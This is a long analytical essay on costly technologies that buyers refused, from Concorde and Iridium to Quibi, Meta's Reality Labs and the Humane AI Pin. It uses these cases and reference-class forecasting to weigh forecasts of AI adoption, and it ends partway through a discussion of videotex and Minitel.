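# How Often Heavily Funded Technologies Fail Because Consumers Refuse Them, and What This Implies for AI Forecasts

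## What counts as a well-funded technology that consumers refused

Consumer refusal is too little uptake of a product that works as its makers promised and is legal to sell, because the intended buyers do not want it at the price on offer. Some technologies fail this way after attracting large sums of money. This kind of failure is less familiar than an engine that never runs or a drug that regulators reject. It also tends to be expensive, because the backers have already paid for development and launch by the time buyers decline.

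AI companies are committing very large sums to data centres and chips based on forecasts that people and firms will use their systems and pay for them. Anyone judging those forecasts would want to know how earlier ones turned out. Finding out takes a method of comparison and a rule for deciding which past cases to include.

Diffusion is the spread of a technology through a population over time, and penetration is the share of potential users or households that have adopted it at a given moment. If 30 of every 100 households own a dishwasher, penetration is 30%, and diffusion is the rise from zero to that level. The penetration of a refused product levels off far below what its backers had planned for, sometimes barely above zero.

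### Forecasting from past cases

A base rate is how often an outcome occurs in a reference class, which is a defined group of comparable cases that includes successes as well as failures. Forecasters take the outside view when they start from the base rate and the inside view when they start from the details of the case at hand.

*From Nobel Prize to Project Management* (Flyvbjerg, 2006) illustrates the difference with a story from the psychologist Daniel Kahneman, who developed these ideas with Amos Tversky. Kahneman was on a team writing a high-school curriculum in Israel. The members guessed that the work would take between 18 and 30 months. Then someone asked the team's curriculum expert how similar teams had done from a similar stage. He said that about 40% had given up and the rest had taken between seven and ten years, and he thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried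 on anyway and finished eight years later, and hardly anyone used the curriculum.

Flyvbjerg turns the outside view into a three-step procedure. The forecaster picks a class of past projects that is broad enough for statistics and narrow enough to be comparable, finds the distribution of outcomes in that class, and places the new project within it. In his railway data, passenger numbers on new lines were on average 51.4% below forecast, and 84% of the forecasts were off by more than 20% in either direction. A planner who expects ten million passengers on a new line should therefore start from about five million, with a wide margin around it.

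The method is best suited to roads and railways, where hundreds of earlier projects resemble the next one. Flyvbjerg concedes that a good class is harder to find for new and unfamiliar technologies, and that forecasts built on precedent can miss unprecedented outcomes. Choosing the class "involves both art and science" (*Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects*, 2013). This is a serious limitation for AI, and a reason to fix the membership rule in advance, because a forecaster who picks cases one at a time can get almost any answer.

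### A rule for admitting cases

A past technology counts as a well-funded product that consumers refused if it meets five conditions:

1. **Money.** Backers spent at least $100 million, in today's dollars, on developing and launching it.
2. **A working product.** It did what its makers advertised, in the hands of ordinary buyers.
3. **Legal sale.** The intended buyers could lawfully buy it and use it for its main purpose.
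4. **A published forecast or target.** The makers, their backers or an outside forecaster put a number on future uptake.
5. **A large shortfall.** Uptake came to less than a quarter of that number by the date the forecast gave, or five years after launch if it gave none. Withdrawal for want of buyers before then also counts.

These thresholds are conventions, and a case that just misses one may be as instructive as a case that just passes. The money threshold excludes ordinary new snacks and gadgets. The cutoff at a quarter of the forecast is strict because forecasts are usually too high, so a cutoff at one half would count the average new railway as refused.

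Under the fourth condition, a product that sells a million units fails if the firm predicted ten million and succeeds if it predicted a million. This is a poor measure of how much people like a product, but it is the right comparison for judging forecasts, because investors commit money based on them.

Causes other than consumer refusal can produce the same flat sales curve. Regulation can stop people who would buy from buying, which can be checked by looking at places where the rule did not apply. With technical failure, buyers turn down something that does not work. A product can also lose to a rival version. Sony's Betamax video recorders lost to the VHS format while households bought video recorders by the million, so the loss fell on Sony and its partners. Fraud is another cause. The blood-testing company Theranos raised hundreds of millions of dollars for machines that could not do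 what it claimed, so its collapse is not evidence about whether patients wanted cheap blood tests.

Delayed adoption is hard to distinguish from refusal, because five years after launch, a product that nobody will ever want can have the same sales as one that everyone will want in fifteen years. Any classification as refused is therefore provisional, and a case moves out of the group if uptake later passes the forecast. Investors may not care much about the distinction, since a fifteen-year wait can also ruin them.

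### Concorde: noise rules and fares

Concorde, the supersonic airliner that Britain and France built under a treaty of 1962, is a good test because both regulation and price limited its use. It was clearly well funded. A written answer in Hansard (1974), the official record of the British Parliament, gives the development estimate as £150–170 million at the start and £1,065 million by the end of 1973, or £575 million with inflation taken out. The 1973 estimate is well over $10 billion in today's money. The aircraft also worked, flying the Atlantic at twice the speed of sound for a quarter of a century.

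Concorde's sales fell far short of the forecasts. According to Owen (2002), *Concorde*, ministers told the British Cabinet in November 1962 that at least 150 to 170 aircraft would sell, although a Cabinet paper from the same month referred to "substantially less than 170". By 1967 sixteen airlines held 74 options, which only reserved places in the delivery queue. Sir George Edwards, who ran the British manufacturer, called them phoney orders. Advertisements in the trade press were meanwhile predicting a market of 350 by 1980. The factories built 16 production aircraft, and the British and French governments in effect gave 14 of them to their own national airlines. Those 14 were less than a tenth of the 150 at the low end of the 1962 forecast.

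The order of events suggests that noise rules were not the main cause of the collapse in Concorde's market. The American aviation regulator, the FAA, banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973, as its *Enabling Supersonic Overland Flight* (2026) recounts, and the operators of New York's Kennedy Airport refused Concorde landing rights in 1976. Pan American and TWA gave up their options to buy Concorde on 31 January 1973, and Owen dates the collapse of the world market to Pan American's decision. The next day, the British minister Michael Heseltine told the Commons that the United States had no regulations to stop Concorde landing (Hansard, 1973).

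Pan American's reasons were financial and concerned an ocean route, where a ban on supersonic flight over land would not apply. Time's *Pan Am's Concorde Retreat* reports the airline's estimates that Concorde would burn two to three times as much fuel per passenger as a Boeing 747 and that fares might have to be 20% above first class. First class was then $888 for a return trip between New York and Paris, so a passenger would pay up to $178 more to save about six hours. Concorde cost $46 million for 108 to 128 seats, against $25 million for a 747 with 375. That is more than five times as much per seat, and crossing in four hours rather than seven would not let Concorde make five times as many trips.

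Noise rules did hurt Concorde's sales prospects. Airlines could see the rules coming, since environmental groups had helped to kill the American supersonic airliner in 1971, and every closed route meant fewer orders. In March 1974 the industry secretary, Tony Benn, still listed Kennedy, Tokyo and Sydney as doubtful. But the figures he gave Parliament that day (Hansard, 1974) show that a wider market would have helped little. None of the £1,070 million spent on development would be recovered. The price that airlines found too high was also below the cost of production, so even if 100 aircraft were sold, Britain's share of the production losses could reach £120 million to £250 million.

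Concorde therefore counts as a refusal, though regulation made matters worse. The buyers who refused it were airlines, acting on a guess about what passengers would pay. Some passengers did pay, and Owen notes that premium fares brought in an operating profit once the airlines had written off the cost of the planes. But there was not enough demand at that price for a fleet of 150.

### Genetically modified foods: who did the refusing?

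Genetically modified (GM) foods come from crops whose genes scientists have altered, usually to resist insects or tolerate weedkiller. Overall, the technology is a commercial success. *Public Acceptance of Plant Biotechnology and GM Crops* (Lucht, 2015) reports that 18 million farmers grew such crops on 13% of the world's arable land in 2014. Lucht works for a Swiss industry association with an interest in the subject, but the planting figures are not seriously disputed. Most of the harvest feeds animals, some of them in Europe. But European shops sell almost no GM food, and people often cite it as the standard example of a technology that consumers rejected.

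Regulation explains much of the gap on the farm. Romanian farmers began planting GM soybeans in 1999, and by 2006 the varieties covered 68% of the country's soy land. Romania then joined the European Union, which had not authorised the crop for cultivation, and the soy area shrank by 70% within two years, even though farmers had not turned against GM soybeans.

Retailers usually decided whether a product stayed on the shelf. The Sainsbury Archive's *Genetically Modified Tomato Puree* (1996) reports that a GM purée went on sale in 100 British supermarkets in February 1996. The tins were clearly labelled, stood beside ordinary purée and were about 18% cheaper by weight, according to The Conversation's *Whatever happened to bans on GM produce in British supermarkets?* When the stock ran out, the shops did not reorder. Friends of the Earth had been campaigning against GM food in European supermarkets,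 and in March 1999 Marks & Spencer became the first British chain to ban it; the others soon followed, according to *Exploring the GMO narrative through labeling*. Marks & Spencer told a parliamentary inquiry that its customers demanded the ban. When pressed on how many, it gave a rather small percentage, though even fewer had asked for GM food.

Shoppers seem to have played some part in the rejection of GM food. *Supermarkets raise resistance to GM produce* (Houchin, 1999) reported jammed customer-care lines and supermarkets that meant to keep GM ingredients out until attitudes changed. Experiments with real money give better evidence of what shoppers would buy. Researchers ran roadside stalls in five European countries and offered identical fruit under three labels: organic, conventional and "spray-free GM". At equal prices, the GM label took around 20% of sales. With a 15% discount on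 GM fruit and a 15% premium on organic, its share rose to 30% in Britain, 36% in Germany and 43% in Sweden. When the researchers gave Germans the same choice in a questionnaire, only 12% said they would buy the GM fruit.

Those results come from a few stalls, and the label's promise of no spraying may have made the product more appealing. Still, a product that takes a fifth of the market at equal prices is far from universally rejected. GM soya oil also stayed on British shelves, and its distributors said that compulsory labelling in 2004 had no effect on sales.

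GM food in Europe therefore does not qualify under the rule. Regulators blocked much of it and shops withdrew most of the rest, so few consumers had the chance to refuse it. The supermarkets, like the airlines, were middlemen guessing what the public would pay for. Concorde's later service confirmed the airlines' guess that only a few people would pay, but the stall experiments suggest that the supermarkets underestimated demand.

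Delay may also have played a part. *The more favorable attitude of the citizens toward GMOs* reports surveys in which the share of EU citizens worried about GM ingredients fell from 66% in 2010 to 27% in 2019. The drop may reflect a change in how the surveys asked the question as well as a change in public opinion, because GM ingredients moved only from sixth of 17 food worries to eighth of 15.

### Restraint by makers

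GM crops also appear on a list that is easy to confuse with a list of consumer refusals. AI Impacts is a research group that studies how societies respond to powerful technologies, especially AI. Its *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* collects cases in which some actor could have expected to gain a lot from a technology but held back because of harms to others. *Incentivized technologies not pursued* names three cases that the group has investigated: geoengineering (deliberate cooling of the climate), nuclear power, and vaccine trials that deliberately infect volunteers. It also lists "GMOs, in some countries" as a plausible case that the group has not yet investigated.

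In all three cases investigated, the obstacle came before any customer's decision. AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* says that climate scientists and activists prevented geoengineering research, and that safety oversight caused a tenfold rise in the cost of building American nuclear plants. No household turned down nuclear electricity because it disliked the product. Ethics boards kept deliberate-infection trials rare.

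Restraint mostly keeps investors from spending money on a technology, whereas consumers refuse a product after its backers have spent the money. AI Impacts doubts how strong the temptation was in its own cases of restraint, because it is unclear who could have profited. The backers of refused products were clearly tempted, since they spent the money. A study of restraint can help predict whether society will hold AI back, but not whether customers will pay for it.

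### One product, a category, or the function itself

Consumers may refuse a single product, a whole category of products, or the function those products serve. AT&T's Picturephone, a video telephone that went on sale in the 1960s, failed as a product, but its function, video calling, later became common.

Concorde was a single product, but supersonic airliners as a category stalled too. Regulation is more to blame for that than for Concorde's own failure. The category may get another trial, because the FAA proposed in 2026 to replace its ban on supersonic flight over land with a limit on the noise that reaches the ground. The function, crossing an ocean by air in hours, always had customers, but they flew on slower jets such as the 747.

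In AI, too, failure can occur at one level but not another. One company's chatbot subscription could fail while chatbots in general prosper, and other software could replace chatbots while demand for machine help with mental work keeps growing. A forecast of one firm's revenue should therefore use the base rate of product failure, while a forecast of all spending on AI should use the rate at which whole categories or functions fail. There is no reason to expect the two rates to be close.

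### Why a list of failures gives no rate

Suppose a researcher collects thirteen well-documented technologies that meet all five conditions. The failure rate in the collection is 100% because the conditions admit only failures. The rate among all comparable technologies depends on how many of them backers funded over the same years. It is 50% if they funded 26, 10% if they funded 130, and 1% if they funded 1,300. More detail about the thirteen doesn't help determine which of these rates is right.

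Statisticians call this selecting on the outcome, and it distorts explanations as well as rates. Suppose eleven of the thirteen refused products asked buyers to change a daily habit. That alone wouldn't show that such products are more likely to be refused, because the car and the mobile phone succeeded and changed habits about as thoroughly as anything has. A trait predicts refusal only if it is more common among the refused products than among the ones people bought.

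Estimating a failure rate requires a list compiled before anyone knew how its entries would fare. Registers of product launches and dated collections of old forecasts qualify because they include entries regardless of what happened next. Kahneman's curriculum expert came close to this standard when he recalled teams at a comparable stage and only then considered how each had ended. But he was working from memory, which is selective. People remember a spectacular failure like Concorde for decades, forget a dull one within a year or two, and soon stop thinking of a completely successful product as a technology.

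## Funded products that never found a mass market

The six products in this section are well remembered and were included because they failed, so they can illustrate why buyers reject products but can't show how often this happens. Several also have another possible explanation for their failure to test against the admission rule: sidewalk rules for the Segway, mobile networks for Iridium, the pandemic for Quibi, and poor performance for the Humane pin.

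### Iridium's satellite phones

Iridium sold a phone that connected to satellites instead of masts. According to a legend in a Harvard Business School case history, Karen Bertiger asked her husband, a Motorola engineer, why he couldn't devise something useful, like a global telephone system that worked. The venture grew to 19 partners and more than $5 billion of investment, according to *Iridium's house of cards* (W. P. Carey School of Business, 2005). That is about $10 billion in today's money. Much of the investment was debt, and by March 1999 Iridium had borrowed about $3.02 billion. The company admitted in its annual report, as quoted in *Iridium* (1999), that it had no meaningful revenue to repay the debt.

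Motorola had promised that Iridium would have close to 5 million users by the end of the 1990s. Service began on 1 November 1998, and by April 1999 Iridium had about 10,000 customers, against a forecast of 52,000. Later counts differ, with the W. P. Carey account giving about 20,000 subscribers and a teaching case from NYU Stern giving 55,000 by the summer. Even the higher figure is about 1% of what Motorola had promised. Iridium missed an interest payment on a $90 million bond in July and filed for bankruptcy in August, nine months after launch.

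People declined mainly because of the price. The satellite handset cost about $3,000 and calls cost several dollars a minute. Customers compared this with mobile phones that already worked in most of the places they went, and *A Case Study of the Satellite Phone Industry* (2005) notes that American carriers were by then selling plans with no roaming fees.

Iridium's satellite phones failed because buyers refused them, and the spread of mobile networks explains why. *Case study*, from the American government's National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics, gives the root cause as "no market demand" and explains why demand was lacking. When development began in 1991, mobile networks covered little ground. By 1998 they were spreading fast through the areas that produced most of the world's calls, which left satellite phones with only the remote places. Iridium's managers did not revise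 their customer targets as this happened. Iridium also did not lose to a better satellite phone, the way Betamax lost to VHS. Its rival ICO filed for bankruptcy two weeks after Iridium, and another, Globalstar, followed in 2002.

Technical failure is a weaker rival explanation. Iridium's phone needed a clear view of the sky, so it worked badly or not at all inside buildings, which was a problem for business travellers in hotels. But the satellites worked, and buyers on ships or in deserts got the service that Iridium had advertised.

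New owners bought Iridium's satellites in 2000 for $25 million, about half a cent for each dollar that Motorola and its partners had spent. They turned to industrial customers, according to SatNews' *An Iridium Story of Never Say Die* (2009), and the American military became a large user. By 2025 Iridium had around two and a half million subscribers, half the number promised for 1999, and most were tracking devices and sensors rather than people with phones. Iridium clearly meets the test of consumer refusal, although its satellites proved useful to industry and the military after the original investors had lost their money.

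### The Segway

The Segway is a two-wheeled, self-balancing electric platform that the rider stands on and steers by leaning. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, spent about $100 million developing it. His backers included the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins, and the company history *Segway LLC* records a valuation of $600 million.

John Doerr of Kleiner Perkins predicted that Segway would reach $1 billion in sales faster than any company before it. Its inventor, Dean Kamen, expected to be making 10,000 machines a week by the end of 2002. He argued that sidewalks would become a second road network and reduce traffic on the roads, according to Fortune's *The Segway rolls into the sunset* (2020).

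A 2006 recall, in which the US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) announced a free software repair for every Segway model on the market, provides a good check on sales. According to CPSC's *Segway Inc Announces Recall to Repair Segway Personal Transporters*, the machines had been on sale since March 2002 at $4,000 to $5,500. Time reported that 23,500 had been sold by the recall. At $5,000 each, that is about $118 million in four and a half years, or 12% of the $1 billion in sales predicted to arrive in record time. Fortune gives a total of 140,000 sold by 2020, which at the same price comes to $700 million over 18 years.

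Sidewalk bans are usually blamed for the Segway's poor sales, but they were probably not the main obstacle in the United States, because sales were low even where the machines were allowed. Before consumer sales began, the company lobbied state legislatures, and more than 30 states changed their laws to allow Segways on sidewalks, though some cities, including San Francisco, still refused. Even if all 23,500 machines had been sold in those states, each would have bought an average of fewer than 800 in four and a half years. Low sales in Britain don't show what buyers wanted, because the law there kept Segways off both roads and pavements.

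Geoffrey Moore, a consultant whose book on marketing new technology shaped Segway's strategy, told Time that owning a Segway brought too many little problems to be worth $5,000. Owners had to find somewhere to park it and somewhere to ride it without annoying pedestrians. It was electronically limited to 12.5 miles an hour, which an ordinary bicycle can match for a tenth of the price. Some of these problems involve the rules, since a buyer who isn't sure where riding is allowed has one more reason to wait. But I doubt clearer rules would have raised sales from 23,500 to 200,000.

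Police forces, security firms and tour companies kept buying Segways in small numbers. The Chinese manufacturer Ninebot bought the company in 2015 and stopped making the original machine in 2020, while selling light electric scooters under the Segway name for a few hundred dollars. The Segway passes the test nearly as clearly as Iridium does, because it worked and most Americans could legally ride it, but very few wanted it at its original price.

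### 3D television

A 3D television uses glasses to show each eye a slightly different picture. Samsung, Sony, Panasonic and LG all brought out sets in 2010, a few months after the 3D film *Avatar* filled cinemas. The makers did not report their 3D spending separately, but the total for four large manufacturers, their advertising and several new television channels must have easily passed $100 million.

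Sony said in late 2009 that 3D models would make up 30% to 50% of the televisions it sold in the year to March 2013. The research firm DisplaySearch forecast sales of 64 million 3D sets a year by 2018.

Manufacturers shipped about 24 million 3D televisions in 2011 and 41 million in 2012, when 3D sets made up nearly a fifth of all televisions shipped. The 2012 total was already two-thirds of the number forecast for 2018. Shipments then fell, and by 2018 almost no new 3D sets were on sale.

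Early sales figures overstated demand for 3D television because makers built 3D into their better sets, so households that wanted a large, sharp screen got 3D whether or not they planned to use it. Viewing figures are more informative. In 2013 about 1.5 million British households had a 3D set, and the BBC estimated that half of them had watched the opening ceremony of the London Olympics in 3D. For the Queen's Christmas message and a children's drama, the share was about 5%. Kim Shillinglaw, who ran the BBC's 3D trial, called watching 3D at home "quite a hassly experience", since viewers had to find their glasses first. Each viewer needed a pair, and active glasses cost around $150 a pair in 2010, on top of the price of the set.

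The best rival explanation is that there wasn't much to watch in 3D, and broadcasters had little reason to make more while audiences were small. The British figures are evidence against it, because they cover households that already owned the equipment and could watch a 3D programme at no extra charge. The American sports network ESPN launched a 3D channel in 2010 and closed it in 2013, citing low uptake. Viewers also continued to pay extra for 3D in cinemas, where the glasses come with the ticket and people aren't doing other things while they watch.

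Samsung dropped 3D from its new televisions in 2016, and LG and Sony followed in 2017. This is only a partial case of consumer refusal, because buyers accepted the sets but ignored the 3D function. A forecast of sets sold would have looked right for three years, even though a forecast of 3D viewing was wrong from the start. Counting AI users by the number of phones and office programs that come with an assistant could likewise overstate how many people use AI.

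### Quibi

Quibi was a subscription video service for phones, with shows cut into episodes of ten minutes or less. Its founder was Jeffrey Katzenberg, a former head of Disney's film studio, and its chief executive was Meg Whitman, who had run eBay. They raised $1.75 billion before launch, much of it from Hollywood studios, and spent heavily on well-known actors and directors.

Quibi aimed for 7.4 million paying subscribers by the end of its first year. It launched in April 2020 at $5 a month with advertisements or $8 without, after a 90-day free trial. In June, The Wall Street Journal reported that it was on pace to sign up fewer than 2 million by the end of the year. When the company announced its closure that October, press reports put the number of paying subscribers at around 500,000, about 7% of the target.

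The app-tracking firm Sensor Tower estimated that only 8% of the people who installed Quibi in its first three days went on to pay, a figure Quibi disputed. Sensor Tower's equivalent estimate for Disney+, which became one of the largest streaming services in the world, was 11%. If both estimates are about right, Quibi converted its early users almost as well as Disney+ did. Quibi's problem was that it had only about a tenth as many of them.

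Quibi's potential customers could already watch short videos for free on their phones through YouTube and TikTok. They could send those videos to friends, but Quibi at first blocked even screenshots of its shows. Subscribers also could not watch on a television until the company added that option some weeks after launch.

"I attribute everything that has gone wrong to coronavirus," Katzenberg told The New York Times in May 2020. He had designed Quibi for spare moments on trains and in queues, and within weeks of the launch his customers were at home. The explanation is reasonable, but it implies that other phone video should have suffered too. TikTok instead had its best quarter for downloads up to that time in early 2020. Longer video also gained, with Netflix adding about 26 million subscribers in the first half of the year and Disney+ growing from 33.5 million at the end of March to 57.5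 million at the end of June. People at home had more time for video and were more willing to subscribe, but they chose other services.

Quibi shut down on 1 December 2020, before commuting recovered, so nobody can know how it would have done among commuters. In their closing letter, Katzenberg and Whitman acknowledged that the idea itself might not have been strong enough to justify a separate service. Investors got back about $350 million, and the streaming company Roku bought the shows, reportedly for less than $100 million. Serial dramas in very short episodes later became a large business in China, so consumers rejected Quibi and its price more than the format. As a single product, Quibi counts as a case of consumer refusal, though its timing leaves some doubt.

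### Reality Labs and the metaverse

Reality Labs is the division of Meta, Facebook's owner, that makes virtual reality headsets and smart glasses. The headsets were meant for the metaverse, a set of shared virtual spaces where people would meet, work and shop. Mark Zuckerberg considered the idea important enough to rename the company after it in October 2021.

The sums are far larger than in the other five cases. Meta (2026) reported operating losses for the division of $17.7 billion in 2024 and $19.2 billion in 2025, and the accounts it published in July add $8.6 billion for the first half of 2026. TechSpot's *Meta's Reality Labs division lost $4.6 billion in Q2 2026* (2026) put total losses since late 2020 at close to $88 billion by then. Output Lag's *Meta Quest headset sales are down* (2026) reported a further loss of $4.13 billion in the third quarter, which brings the total to about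 $92 billion. From the start of 2024 to September 2026, the division lost nearly nine dollars for every dollar of revenue.

Only part of that went to the metaverse, because the same budget also pays for the glasses and long-range research. Meta doesn't publish the split.

In his 2021 letter announcing Facebook's new name, Meta, Zuckerberg hoped that the metaverse would reach a billion people within a decade and host hundreds of billions of dollars of commerce. Meta had sold nearly 20 million Quest headsets by early 2023, The Verge reported from an internal presentation. That is a respectable number for a games machine, but only about 2% of a billion. Meta's internal goal for Horizon Worlds, its main virtual social space, was 500,000 monthly users by the end of 2022. That October, The Wall Street Journal reported from company documents that it had fewer than 200,000.

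Price does not explain much of this, because the cheapest Quest has often sold for about $300, less than many games consoles. Buyers seem to have lost interest, since the same documents indicated that more than half of Quest headsets were out of use six months after purchase. A headset is heavy, makes some people sick, and shuts the wearer off from the room. Apple's Vision Pro, a far more capable device at $3,499, also sold poorly, which suggests the problem is with headsets in general rather than Meta's in particular.

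In October 2026 Zuckerberg told investors that Meta would slow its virtual reality spending so that AI could come first, and would "only ship new devices when we have major breakthroughs". That may reduce headset sales from now on, but it can't explain the empty virtual worlds of 2022, when Meta was spending freely on headsets and ChatGPT had not yet appeared.

Meta's smart glasses have done much better. Meta makes them with EssilorLuxottica, the eyewear group that owns Ray-Ban, and they look like ordinary glasses but have a camera, speakers and an AI assistant. The two companies sold about 2 million pairs between the launch in October 2023 and the end of 2024, and more than 7 million in 2025. In the first half of 2026, Meta shipped 3.4 million of the 4.2 million AI glasses shipped worldwide, according to figures from the research firm Omdia in EconoTimes' *EssilorLuxottica Reports 20% Wearables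 Growth as Privacy Scrutiny Builds* (2026). That brings the total to around 12 million pairs.

Growth has slowed since. EssilorLuxottica's *Chiffre d'affaires T3* (2026) shows that revenue from wearables, which include hearing devices, rose 20% to €486 million in the third quarter of 2026. Sales of the Ray-Ban glasses grew more slowly than earlier in the year, according to a Reuters report carried by KSL, *Ray-Ban maker's shares jump as strong eyewear sales temper AI glasses worries*. Norway plans a temporary ban on AI glasses in places such as parks, beaches and schools, so regulation may soon complicate this case as it did Concorde's. At Reality Labs, the extra revenue from glasses did not make up for falling Quest sales, and the division's revenue fell to $443 million in the quarter from the $470 million reported a year earlier in Newsio's *Meta's Reality Labs posts $4.4 billion loss in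 third quarter* (2025).

The recovery is real but partial, and it belongs to a different product, since using Ray-Bans to identify a plant is not using the metaverse. Meta expects the division to lose $18 billion to $19 billion in 2026 and about $15 billion in 2027. Its next virtual reality device is a pair of light glasses tethered to a small computer, due in spring 2027 at $1,299.99. Zuckerberg's decade runs until 2031, so under the admission rule the metaverse cannot yet count as refused, although it is very far behind at the halfway point.

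### The Humane AI Pin

Two former Apple employees, Imran Chaudhri and Bethany Bongiorno, founded Humane to make a device that would let people leave their phones in their pockets. Its AI Pin was a small square worn on a shirt or jacket. It answered spoken questions, took photographs, made calls and projected text onto the palm of the hand. Humane raised about $230 million from investors including Microsoft and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI.

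Humane hoped to sell 100,000 of its AI Pins in the first year at $699 each, plus $24 a month for a phone line and the AI service. By early April 2024, as shipping began, it had about 10,000 orders, according to The New York Times. The Verge later reported that returns outnumbered new purchases between May and August, leaving about 7,000 pins with customers.

Poor performance explains much of the Humane AI Pin's failure to find a mass market. Reviewers found the pin slow, prone to overheating and often wrong, and its projected text was hard to read in daylight. In June 2024 Humane told owners to stop using the charging case because of a fire risk. The pin did not do what Humane advertised, so under the admission rule it counts as a technical failure rather than a consumer refusal.

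There are signs that a better pin would also have struggled. Humane began taking orders in November 2023, and the first full reviews came out in April 2024, so most of the 10,000 orders came from people who had seen the company's demonstrations but no bad reviews. Those orders still reached only a tenth of the target. Enthusiasts usually order first, so a fast rise later was unlikely, though good reviews might have helped.

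The Rabbit R1, another AI gadget that disappointed reviewers that spring, is a rough comparison. It cost $199 with no subscription and sold about 100,000 units, so faults alone did not keep buyers away from a cheap device. But that autumn, its founder said only about 5,000 people used it on a given day. Owners of both gadgets already had phones that could run ChatGPT for free. Iridium's customers in 1998 likewise had mobile phones that were good enough.

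Humane cut the price of its pin to $499 in October 2024. In February 2025 HP agreed to pay $116 million for most of Humane's assets, including staff and patents. The pins stopped working ten days later.

### The six cases compared

| Product | Money | Forecast or target | Sales or use | Main reason buyers declined | What became of it | Refusal? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iridium | Over $5 billion | Nearly 5 million users by the end of 1999 | At most 55,000 by summer 1999 | Mobile phones were cheaper and good enough | Sold for $25 million; now serves remote and industrial users | Yes, cleanly |
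| Segway | $100 million | $1 billion in sales in record time | 23,500 by 2006; 140,000 by 2020 | $5,000 for a slow ride with awkward parking | Production ended in 2020 | Yes, cleanly |
| 3D television | Not published | 64 million sets a year by 2018 | 41 million in 2012, almost none by 2018 | Glasses were a nuisance at home | Makers dropped it in 2016–17 | In part: people bought the sets and ignored the 3D |
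| Quibi | $1.75 billion | 7.4 million subscribers in a year | About 500,000 | Free short video was already on the phone | Closed after eight months | Yes, with doubt about timing |
| Reality Labs and the metaverse | About $92 billion in losses | A billion people by 2031 | Nearly 20 million headsets by early 2023 | Owners stopped using the headsets | Spending on headsets slowed; smart glasses sell well | In part: the deadline is still ahead |
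| Humane AI Pin | About $230 million | 100,000 pins in a year | About 10,000 | It worked badly, and phones did the same job | HP bought the assets; the pins stopped working | No: technical failure, with signs of weak demand |

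## Technologies refused at first and adopted later

Some of the products in the last section, or similar ones, later attracted customers. Very short dramas prospered in China after Quibi closed, and Iridium's satellite service gained paying customers after Motorola and its partners had lost their money. Later demand was much larger in four other cases: AT&T's Picturephone, the text services called videotex, the early office fax machine and Webvan's grocery deliveries. Buyers rejected each of these at first, but roughly 20 to 40 years after its launch, large numbers of people were using something that served the same purpose.

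### The Picturephone

AT&T, which ran most of the American telephone network as a monopoly, showed the Picturephone at the New York World's Fair in 1964. That year it also opened public booths in New York, Chicago and Washington, where a three-minute call cost $16 to $27, according to Invention & Technology's *Sometimes A Dumb Notion*. In 1970 it began offering sets to homes and offices in Pittsburgh. The service cost $160 a month, more than $1,000 in today's money, for 30 minutes of calls, according to Engadget.

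Company officials predicted 100,000 subscribers by 1975, a million by 1980 and 3 million by the mid-1980s. In a 1969 study for AT&T, the Institute for the Future also predicted 3 million sets by 1985, with revenue of $5 billion a year, or about $139 a month per set. The forecast therefore assumed that millions of customers would pay not much less than the price that customers in Pittsburgh would soon refuse.

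A year after AT&T launched the Picturephone in Pittsburgh, the city had 33 sets. By 1973 about 450 were in use across the country, less than 0.5 per cent of the number forecast for 1975, and AT&T stopped trying to sell the service nationally that year. By July 1974 Pittsburgh had five sets, according to an AT&T history that BizTech (2017) quotes. Development had cost about half a billion dollars.

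The price reflected real costs, since the picture took up about 300 times as much transmission capacity as the voice, and each set needed three pairs of wires with an amplifier every mile. Both callers also needed a set, so each of Pittsburgh's 33 subscribers could make video calls to at most 32 others.

Cheaper videophones also failed. According to Digital Trends, AT&T released a colour model for ordinary telephone lines in 1992 at $1,499, cut the price by $500 the next year and had given up by 1995. Michael Noll, a former AT&T manager, concluded that cost and technology had little to do with the failure. He wrote in *Anatomy of a failure* (1992) that the picture added little to a telephone call and made it worse for some users. When he polled his lecture audiences, according to NYU Poly Archives' *The PicturePhone*, some people wanted to see the person at the other end, hardly any wanted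 to be seen, and several would have paid extra to keep video off their line.

The Picturephone competed mainly with the ordinary phone call, although AT&T had advertised it as a replacement for business travel. A trial in Phoenix, Arizona, linked the courts and the jail to the public defender's office. *When Media Are New*, a 2010 history of electronic media by John Carey and Martin Elton, reports that lawyers and prisoners talked more but the lawyers made as many visits as before. The city wanted to keep the system. Controlled experiments found that sound alone was as good as video for many business purposes. People on a voice call can also walk about or look for a document. Most callers therefore gained very little from the Picturephone for the extra $160 a month.

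By the mid-2000s a webcam cost $50 to $100 and video calls were free. Laptops and phones later came with built-in cameras, so nobody had to buy a videophone. Skype, the internet calling service, reported in its 2010 share filing that video made up about 40% of its users' call minutes. In 2020 the pandemic moved meetings and family visits onto video. Chris Harrison, a Carnegie Mellon computer scientist quoted in Young (2020), *Fifty Years Into "Picturephones," CMU Revamps Original Machine With Modern Twist*, says this change was fast because people already knew the technology and suddenly needed it. Mass use came 40 years after the Picturephone's Pittsburgh launch if it began with Skype, or 50 years after if it began with the pandemic.

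### Videotex and Minitel

Videotex sent pages of text and simple graphics down a telephone line to a television set or a small terminal. The British Post Office had been counting on a videophone of its own to bring in new telephone traffic. It revived videotex, which it had put aside, partly because the Picturephone's poor results in the United States ended that hope. Its service, Prestel, opened in London in 1979. A household had to rent a terminal for £8 to £10 a month, pay for time and often for each page, and tie up both the telephone and the television while reading. In the early 1980s businesses accounted for about 90% of use.

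American companies nevertheless expected a mass market for videotex. *The Market for New Residential Services* (Carey, 1991) reports that their forecasts for 1990 ranged from 4 million to 25 million households, but there were only about one million subscribers that December. Viewtron, a venture of AT&T and the newspaper group Knight Ridder, opened in southern Florida in 1983 with a $900 terminal that could only run Viewtron. The partners soon cut the price to $600, less than the terminal cost to make. They closed the service in 1986 after spending more than $50 million, and a similar venture in California, Gateway, closed the same month.

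From 1983, France's state telephone company offered a free videotex terminal, the $167 Minitel, to households that would do without a paper telephone directory. It had given away five million by early 1990, worth about $835 million at that price. Looking up a number was free, and other services cost about $10 an hour. In *From Information to Communication*, the philosopher Andrew Feenberg points out that all the technology in the French system was also available in the countries where videotex had failed. He attributes the French system's success to social inventions.

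The free terminal was an important difference, but its adoption is clearer evidence that people will accept a free device than of how much they wanted the service. In the early 1990s the average terminal was used for less than three minutes a day, and a tenth of the terminals accounted for half the use. Sexual chat lines were among the most popular services. The French government said that savings on printed directories more than paid for the free terminals, but some observers complained that there was never a clear public account of the costs and revenues, and some compared Minitel to Concorde.

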